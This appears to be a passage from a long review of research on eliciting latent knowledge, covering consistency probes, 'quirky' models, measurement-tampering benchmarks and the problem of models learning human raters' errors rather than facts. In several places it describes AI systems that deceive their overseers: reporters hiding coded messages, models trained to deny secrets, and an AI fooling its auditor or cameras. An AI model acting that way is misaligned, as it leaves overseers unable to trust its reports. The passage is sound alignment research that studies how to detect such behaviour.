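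A more popular idea was to reward answers that help another AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would not help, but a reporter could pass information to the other AI in code, through its choice of words or through invented answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Restricting the wording and checking for contradictions makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

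Another group of proposals relied on continuity. In one example, a robber repeatedly puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until the tenth attempt fits between two camera frames. The translator reports much the same events on the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator suddenly changes its answer. A penalty on sudden changes would catch the simulator if the predictor represents similar situations in similar ways, but the predictor might not do so. If it stores its knowledge as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" to one barely changes the representation but can greatly change the situation it describes.

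A later post, *ELK Proposal*, suggests making the predictor do part of its thinking through a simulated human mind, so that translating its knowledge into human terms would improve its predictions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, found a counterexample. The predictor could instead help the simulated human by showing what imaginary extra cameras would record. This would be useful in training, but a clever enough robber could fool the imaginary cameras too. The post estimates a 90% chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

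### Why "human simulator" is a misleading name

After the improved counterexample, the "human simulator" reporter no longer has to reason like a person or make recognizably human mistakes. The Alignment Research Center explains that it has in mind a model of the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps people train another, and so on. Such a reporter could be right about almost everything that any person has ever checked.

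Some entrants proposed detecting the simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behavior, but ARC answered that a scrambled version of the simulator would not resemble one. The evaluator also doesn't have to be a person, since a reporter trained on the results of automatic tests could learn to predict those results. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the more accurate term "evaluation simulator".

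They also turn parts of ARC's informal argument into theorems. In their framework, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. A risk model learns to predict which patients doctors test through the same mechanism. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any of the equally successful agents may produce either an honest agent or a simulator.

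The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honest reporting based on behavior alone, but it gives no probability, so it does not show that honest reporting is unlikely. Real training tends to find some solutions more easily than others, and developers can also use information about a model's internal workings. The theorem also assumes that the human and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so it does not cover the mismatch that Christiano and colleagues consider a central difficulty.

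### Probes that look for consistency

Researchers can examine a network's internal activity by training a small classifier, called a probe, on it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) trained probes without labeled answers, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text that ended in "Yes" and another that ended in "No". They adjusted the internal activity to remove the average difference between the two endings. The probe then assigned each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimized

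L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The right-hand term prevents the probe from always answering 0.5. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two answers of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five language models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for favoring one answer, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups of answers is true, so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

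The more relevant test for ELK used misleading prompts. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model still represented the right answers while giving more wrong ones. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because such prompts did not mislead most of the models tested.

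### When the probe finds somebody's opinion

Consistency is a weak test of truth. Christiano and colleagues had considered penalizing reporters for inconsistent answers, but suspected that a bad reporter could always keep its answers consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result about the probes in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Take any yes/no property h of a question, such as whether it contains the letter q, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero, just as it would be for a perfect probe for truth.

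The property a probe finds depends on what stands out in the network's activity. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed".

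They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random. The probes predicted whether Alice thought the review was positive and largely ignored the review itself. The prompt emphasized her opinion by describing her as an expert whose answers everyone copied. Another model, in a version trained to follow instructions, needed even more emphasis before the effect was as clear.

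In a subtler experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. The probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had to classify texts by topic. On texts about companies, where her view mattered, almost half of the probes learned her opinion. The probes did relatively well on other texts.

Unlike a random "Banana", opinions are common in real text, and a language model has to represent them to predict what people will write. A probe that finds an opinion is a simple version of the human simulator. Later work found that unsupervised methods sorted political statements by leaning instead of accuracy, which suggests that the problem extends beyond the Alice example.

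### Quirky models

Developers usually have some reliable labels for easy questions, so they don't have to rely on consistency alone. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a probe trained on such labels still reports the truth when the model no longer does.

The researchers made 96 models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. They trained each model to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers then trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob.

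In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe could learn to detect either. This is a small-scale version of the choice between the direct translator and a simulator. In Bob's prompts, the best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it still recovered 75%. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's labels and 0.87 for one trained on the truth.

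Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe performed nearly as well as on the best layer, a rule that needs no labels from Bob's prompts. Consistency probes rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers, but they were less accurate. They recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on all the questions, even though their advantage was supposed to be that they could use unlabeled questions.

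The paper also tests a method that flags unusual internal activity without identifying the right answer. Christiano proposed this approach to ELK in 2022. The method records normal activity on Alice's easy questions and measures how far each new case departs from it. The best detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Such an alarm would warn the vault's owner that something was odd, which might be enough to reject a plan.

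These results support the view that networks keep a representation of the truth that is easy to read. But the models were trained to answer correctly on half of their prompts, and Bob's mistakes followed simple rules. A model trained for years on the approval of people with many different misconceptions might store the truth in a form that is harder to read. The training method made some difference even in these experiments. The best probe recovered 76% of the gap on average after a light form of fine-tuning that changes relatively little in the network, compared with 69% after full fine-tuning.

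### Measurement tampering

In the vault example, the predictor learns to predict what the cameras will show, and nobody trains it to give true answers. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets with this feature, including a version of the vault written in Python.

Each example in that dataset is a short program. The vault is a list that contains a diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. The program then takes three measurements: the highest shine of any item in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and other code has already set the shine reading and the description to indicate a diamond. All three measurements are therefore positive even though the diamond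 is gone.

The model learns to predict the measurements from the code. For some simple programs, called trusted, the measurements are always right. For the other, less trusted programs, they are sometimes wrong, and nobody tells the model when. The task is to separate real positives, which make up 40% of the less trusted training examples, from fake ones, which make up 10%.

One method looks for cases where the measurements disagree. If the shine reading is positive and the hardness reading is negative, somebody may have tampered with one but not the other. A probe trained to recognize this partial tampering might also recognize tampering with all the measurements. This was one of four methods that beat the simple baselines on the Python vault, and it did best on a dataset of stories about an AI that either earns a profit or fools its auditor into thinking it has.

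On the stories, though, every method fell far short of a probe trained on the true answers, which was almost perfect. ARC's original strategy of training a new probe on the trusted stories alone did worse than guessing. The probe tended to rate the fakes above the real successes, because whatever distinguished success from failure in the simple stories indicated the opposite in the complicated ones.

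None of the new methods helped with the fourth task, judging whether a program was correct from its test results. The models did poorly on this task even when Roger and colleagues trained them on the truth, so they may have had little knowledge to elicit. Mallen and colleagues argue that the whole benchmark is less like supervising a capable model that knows the true answers, because its models never learned to give them. This difference may explain why Mallen and colleagues got so much better results with their quirky models, but it also means that the quirky models avoid part of the problem in the vault.

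### Secrets, personas and ideal evaluators

All of these experiments used models that are now several generations old, the largest with 70 billion parameters. More recent research has moved from yes-or-no probes towards getting the model, or a second network, to describe what the model knows in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes systems that train a separate decoder to interpret a model's internal activity, but it instead trains an alternate persona within the model. This persona has direct access to the same internal states and reveals what the main persona leaves out.

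In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. An auditor then had to guess the secret using various techniques, some of which drew on the model's internal activity. The most effective techniques used only the model's text. They supplied the beginning of a reply for the model to continue, and the continuation often revealed the secret.

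This is a useful test of whether auditors can catch a model that hides something, and many of the techniques beat simple baselines. But the researchers had planted the secrets, which were facts a person could easily understand, so they could score every guess. An auditor who hears about an unknown effect in transistors has no known answer to check the claim against.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on judgments of varying quality and tells it how good the oversight was in each case. After training, developers ask the model for the judgment of an ideal evaluator, which never appeared in the training data. The hope is that the model can learn how answers change as evaluators improve and continue the trend.

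Some entrants for the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) prize had proposed much the same thing, and ARC objected that the trend may not lead to the truth. If the data doesn't record which evaluator produced each label, the model may learn to simulate an evaluator who is slightly better than the best one in the data but still misses some tampering. If the data does record this, the model may learn what each level of oversight produced, and then behave unpredictably when asked for a level that has never existed. People could test whether this happens in practice by holding back their best evaluators' judgments and checking whether the model predicts them, though this would test the trend only up to the best human judgment.

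### Does the worst case matter?

ARC wants a method that works however training shapes the network. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon after AI reaches that level, with little warning and too little time to replace it. They also argue that the worst case is easier to study, because they can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. Friedl and colleagues still treated the problem as unsolved in 2026 and offered no solution.

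Rare failures also matter in practice because the vault's AI searches for plans that look good. Suppose it considers a million plans, of which 10,000 would fool the cameras, and the reporter exposes 99.9% of those. The remaining ten look perfect to both the cameras and the reporter. If honest plans seldom look perfect, the search is likely to choose one of the ten. Best-of-N sampling selects a chatbot's most persuasive errors in the same way.

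The other view, which the Alignment Research Center describes as common among machine learning researchers, is that real networks are likely to learn the direct translator. The predictor has already worked out what is going on, so reading off the answer should be easier than building a model of a person. A small model may well learn to answer honestly early in training, when it has few other ways to answer. As the model grows, it can keep its honest answers up to date through small changes, without the large change needed to switch to simulating a person.

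In ARC's counterexample, the predictor develops a second, quite different way of predicting the world. The reporter then needs a new translation for it, and using a human simulator instead might be easier. The reporter could end up giving true answers about some things and the answers people expect about others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

The experiments only partly answer the question. In the quirky models, probes trained on easy questions usually found the truth, and they recovered more of the gap in more capable models, as the optimistic view predicts. In Roger's stories, the same strategy failed when the model had learned only from measurements. In the weak-to-strong experiments, students copied their supervisor almost completely once its judgments were easy to predict. Larger models will probably be better at both representing the world and predicting people, so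 the outcome depends on which of the two becomes easier to use.

A method that sometimes fails can still be useful if nobody uses it to guide the search. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe need not be more accurate than human reviewers, as long as it makes different mistakes. If reviewers miss 10% of tampering and a probe independently misses 20%, only 2% gets past both. If the probe has learned to predict the reviewers' judgments, it misses whatever they miss, and 10% still gets past both.

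## What determines whether a model learns the decider or the fact

A probe that predicts reviewers' judgments and a risk score that follows doctors' orders both reflect the people who decided rather than the facts. The nine cases differ in ways that affect how much harm this does and what a developer can do about it.

| Case | Role of the decision | Does the truth arrive later? | Deciders' errors | Who sees more? | Does anything optimize against the decider? | What has worked |
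|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk scores | Input, sometimes label | Yes, but often only through a diagnosis | Shared, where nobody suspects illness | Doctor | No | In part, a retrained model that warns before the first order |
| Heart attack tests | Gate | Often within weeks | Mostly shared | Doctor | No | Test results as labels, later events, comparing shifts |
| Knee X-rays and health costs | Label | Partly, through patients' reports and later illness | Shared | Equal for X-rays, doctor for costs | No | New labels |
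| Bail | Gate or label | Only for released defendants | Both noise and shared | Judge | No | Outcome labels, comparing lenient and strict judges |
| Content moderation | Label and gate | Seldom, and some rules have no separate truth | Both | Reviewer | Not in training | Labels from people who have read the rule |
| Chess, driving and writing | Label, sometimes input | Usually, except for much of what people write | Both | Equal in chess, often the expert elsewhere | No | Low temperature against noise, trials that expose misleading inputs |
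| Chatbot preferences | Label | For programs and some advice | Both, but optimization removes the noise | Often the model | Yes | Automatic tests, ratings after a simulated outcome |
| Weak supervisors | Label | Yes, researchers hold the answers | Both, often hard to imitate | Student | No | Confidence loss and consistent labels, on some tasks |
| ELK | Label | Not for the cases that matter | Shared | Model | Yes, in the vault story | Nothing in general, probes in some test models |

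In hospitals and courts, the decider often has more information than the model. Emergency doctors had read the ECG and judges had seen the defendant, so a model can gain from their decisions. In eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the model has more information than the people who label its training data. It can learn from their labels which question they are asking, but after that, fitting the labels more closely mostly replaces its own answers with worse ones. The same is true when a strong student model is trained on a weak supervisor's labels.

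Medical outcomes also usually become known eventually. A missed heart attack often becomes apparent within weeks, but nobody may ever learn whether a chatbot was right to advise someone to change jobs. When outcomes stay unknown, both the remedies and the evidence for them are limited. Every success in the last column comes from a task where researchers could check the model against something, such as test results, court records or answers they had written themselves. The table therefore contains no direct evidence of how well any remedy works when people cannot check the fact.

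RLHF is the only case in which training rewards a model for changing what the decider believes. As a result, an estimate of how often raters accept wrong answers may be too low by the end of training, whereas researchers can estimate how often doctors miss blockages and correct for it. The vault's AI would have a similar incentive, but that example is a thought experiment.

### Do more capable models copy errors more faithfully?

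In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that models trained on human ratings learn the raters' errors. Raters make systematic errors that follow fairly simple patterns, so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts those errors and gives higher scores to outputs that lead raters into them. A better learner comes closer to that predictor, and a powerful system that maximized those scores would do whatever produced high ratings, however bad the result.

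In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, described how a model might learn the fact rather than the decider. A model trained only to predict its data will probably form concepts such as "tree", because they summarize what matters for predicting distant events. It may form a usable concept of human values for the same reason. If developers then train it on flawed labels about what people want, it could fit them most easily by reusing that concept. The labels have to be good enough to point to the concept, but too poor for the model to learn how people produced them. Wentworth doubted that labels can always meet both conditions. He gave a 70% chance that training for prediction produces a simple representation of human values, and a 10% to 20% chance that the later training would then use it.

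A rough calculation shows how more data could lead a model to learn the decider rather than the fact. Suppose a model already has a concept of the fact, and 1% of the labels depart from it, following a pattern. Recording the departures as unexplained exceptions takes about 0.08 bits per label, which is about 80 bits for 1,000 labels and 81,000 bits for a million. If describing the pattern takes 5,000 bits, learning it saves bits only when there are more than about 62,000 labels. A model that already understood human psychology could describe the pattern in fewer bits, so it would reach that point with fewer labels.

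Optimists think capable models already represent the fact and need only a hint to report it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that these estimates improve with scale. Yudkowsky argues that experience corrects a system's false beliefs about the world, because they lead to wrong predictions, but does not correct its goals in the same way. He and the optimists can therefore agree that a capable model will represent many facts accurately, but they disagree about whether training on human labels will make it act on those facts or on its predictions of the raters' judgments.

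Wentworth discusses this distinction with Eli Tyre in a 2023 dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. A model might have one concept of human happiness and another of the process that produces ratings. Whenever the two conflict in training, following the ratings earns more reward, so Wentworth expects strong optimization to favor the rating process. Tyre suggests that a model may learn simpler lessons, such as not hurting people, before it has any detailed concept of how the ratings arise. But the model would have to generalize from particular forbidden acts to a principle against harming people, without generalizing further to the rule that it should do whatever earns a high rating.

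### Testing the dispute against the cases

The human decision can be a simpler concept to learn than the fact. The best predictions of emergency doctors' testing decisions used far fewer variables than the best predictions of test results. Chang and Wiens built this into their simulations by making the chance of a test depend on a linear function of the features and the disease on a nonlinear one. A network reproduced radiologists' knee grades much more accurately than it predicted pain, though part of the difference comes from noise in pain reports.

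Greater capability has helped models predict both people and facts. The newest Maia predicts human chess moves better than the original, and larger versions of GPT-3 repeated more misconceptions. But larger students copied fewer of their weak supervisors' mistakes, and probes recovered more of the truth from more capable quirky models. Canavan and colleagues recently trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.67 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.87 on one with 70 billion.

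In another of their experiments, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a math problem from two options. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution instead usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. The opinion evidently affected the methods more than the superficial feature did, even though neither was related to the right answer.

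The most controlled test varies how predictable the errors are while keeping their number the same. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on math problems in which half of the solutions were wrong. The score is the correct solution's share of the total probability the model assigns to it and to all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the data would score 50%.

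| How the wrong solutions arose | Score, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Random choice among possible errors | 55% to 57% |
| One false rule applied throughout | 49% to 51% |
| Choice of error determined by a digit in the problem | 43% to 45% |

Models favored the truth slightly when the errors were random, but not when the errors followed one consistent rule, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. The third result is harder to interpret because a score below 50% could mean that the model had moved towards the false solutions or only that it was less confident in the correct one. The model still gave the correct solution more probability than the particular wrong one the pattern selected.

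Krestnikov also found that models did not filter out a false rule more strongly when it took longer to describe. The scores were 56%, 52%, 53% and 51% for rules with 1, 4, 16 and 64 constants. Krestnikov therefore withdrew an earlier explanation based on compression, and the calculation in bits above warrants the same caution. As an exception to the main finding, models did favor the truth over the one-constant rule.

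These models had no earlier knowledge of mathematics, so the experiment does not test Wentworth's case, in which the model has the right concept before training on the labels. The weak-to-strong experiments test something like it, because their student models already had the knowledge. The students still copied the supervisor almost completely when its judgment was easy to predict.

Size alone therefore matters less than how easily a model can predict the decider's errors compared with the fact, and how much data and training it has to learn those errors. Yudkowsky is probably right about raters in this respect, because many of their errors, such as favoring answers that agree with the user, are easy to predict from the conversation. The cases give less support to the idea that a capable model must end up following the raters, since Wentworth's window may stay open when labels are few or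 training stops early.

### New labels and experiments

Collecting new labels and running experiments both require someone to measure the fact, so neither works when no one can. Researchers can still get an answer by using several deciders, modeling errors explicitly or reading the trained model's internal states, but nobody can confirm that the answer is right.

Using a new label requires a way to measure the fact, or something closer to it, without relying on the original decider. Recorded outcomes do not always provide one. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies a child abuse hotline whose staff decide which calls to investigate. The models in use predict whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. A child can be in danger without being removed from home, so the staff's decisions contain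 information about some risks that this supposedly more objective label misses.

Natural experiments assume that chance determines which decider handles a case and that the deciders differ only in the decision under study. Hospital shifts and bail judges roughly meet these conditions. Deliberate randomization removes the need for these assumptions and can also cover cases every decider would have rejected.

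Experiments can also show whether a prediction improves anyone's life. Liu and colleagues recommend separately studying predictions, the decisions people make with them, and the outcomes. They cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. In another study, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended job programs for the unemployed, but the caseworkers largely ignored it, so even a perfect model of the world would have changed little.

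### Several deciders

Combining several people's decisions assumes that their errors are at least partly independent. Many records contain only one person's decision on each case, so De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate agreement indirectly. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, then estimate how much each expert's past cases influenced each prediction. If the model is confident and many experts influenced the prediction, the method treats the experts as consistent and learns from their decision. Otherwise, it learns from the recorded outcome. At the hotline, this improved precision on cases whose risk is not reflected in foster care placements.

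Consistent experts can still be wrong. In Wen and colleagues' blog-post test, the human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. Li and Cai point out that when combining supervisors, knowing how accurate each one is and how much their errors overlap is not enough to determine the best weights, because the student will learn some of their errors but not others.

Labels from several deciders can also help show whether a task has one right answer for everyone or a different one for each person, and Chew and colleagues offer a way to assess which is more plausible. Their method could help a content moderation team decide whether to investigate a disagreement or choose a panel, but the method cannot detect a mistake that everyone makes.

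### Explicit models of the decider's errors

If a developer knows how often deciders make each kind of error, the formula for yes/no labels can be reversed:

E[Y|X] = (E[D|X] − β) / (1 − α − β)

In the hypothetical hospital, the label "diagnosed" has no false alarms, so β is zero. Doctors miss 10% of the blockages in patients with chest pain and 70% of those in patients with nausea. Dividing the learned 9% by 0.9 and the learned 3% by 0.3 gives the true rate of 10% in both groups. But if the hospital knows only that doctors miss 40% of blockages overall, and divides both learned rates by 0.6, it gets 15% and 5%. The average is now right, but blockages still appear three times as common in patients with chest pain as in those with nausea.

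Chang and Wiens try to avoid this by modeling who gets tested. They train one model to predict the chance of a test and another to predict disease. They use the real result for each tested patient and the disease model's own estimate for each untested one. They then retrain the disease model so that its estimate, multiplied by the chance of a test, also fits the recorded diagnoses, and repeat these steps. In simulations and a partly simulated sepsis task, this reduced bias between groups without worsening the overall ranking of patients.

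The method assumes that doctors do not use private information to pick out the sicker patients among those with the same recorded features. The nausea patients in the hypothetical hospital violate that assumption. The method also cannot learn about patients who have no chance of being tested.

For chatbots, the equivalent is a model of what the rater believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people value certain features of what an AI does, such as whether a robot hand has grasped an object. If rᵢ is the value of feature i, bᵢ is how far the rater believes it is present, and aᵢ is how far it really is, then

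rating = Σᵢ bᵢ · rᵢ

true value = Σᵢ aᵢ · rᵢ

Suppose a robot hand is hovering in front of an object, and a rater gives it 10 points because they think it is gripping the object. Ordinary training would assign the 10 points to hovering. A developer who knows what the rater believed can instead assign them to grasping and give hovering zero.

Ratings may not be enough to separate the values of different features. If the rater always believes that a grasped object is also secure, the ratings reveal only the combined value of being grasped and being secure. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in the beliefs attributed to the rater causes only a limited error in the estimated value of a policy.

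Raters' preferences also depend on what they believe the AI can do. A rater who thinks a robot is clumsy may prefer a longer route that keeps it away from the stairs, while one who trusts its balance prefers the shorter route. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which such beliefs significantly affected preferences and simple interventions could change them. Developers could therefore correct some errors by telling raters what the system can do, which is easier than modeling their beliefs.

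When no one can check the fact, a developer has to estimate the errors on easier cases and assume that deciders err in the same way on the hard ones. Lang and Forré suggest an untested alternative. They would use a capable model's internal representation to estimate what happened, and prompt the same model to think like a typical human evaluator to estimate what the rater believed. This would make a human simulator useful as a record of the rater's mistakes. But it works only if the model represents the truth in a usable form and if the prompt changes that representation in the right way, which Lang and Forré call the most speculative part of the proposal.

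### Reading internal states

Probes and similar methods work only if the model represents the fact, the representation is readable, and the method finds it instead of something more prominent. They are the only kind of method designed for questions people cannot check, but their failures are also the hardest to notice. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method for detecting when AI systems break the law in ways people would miss might seem adequate until it failed catastrophically.

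A model's confidence may not show whether it has learned the decider or the fact. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* proposes correcting a biased student by retraining it on its most confident cases, which helps only if its confidence follows the fact more closely than the bias. When Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer, the methods' confidence was about as high on the opinions as on the math.
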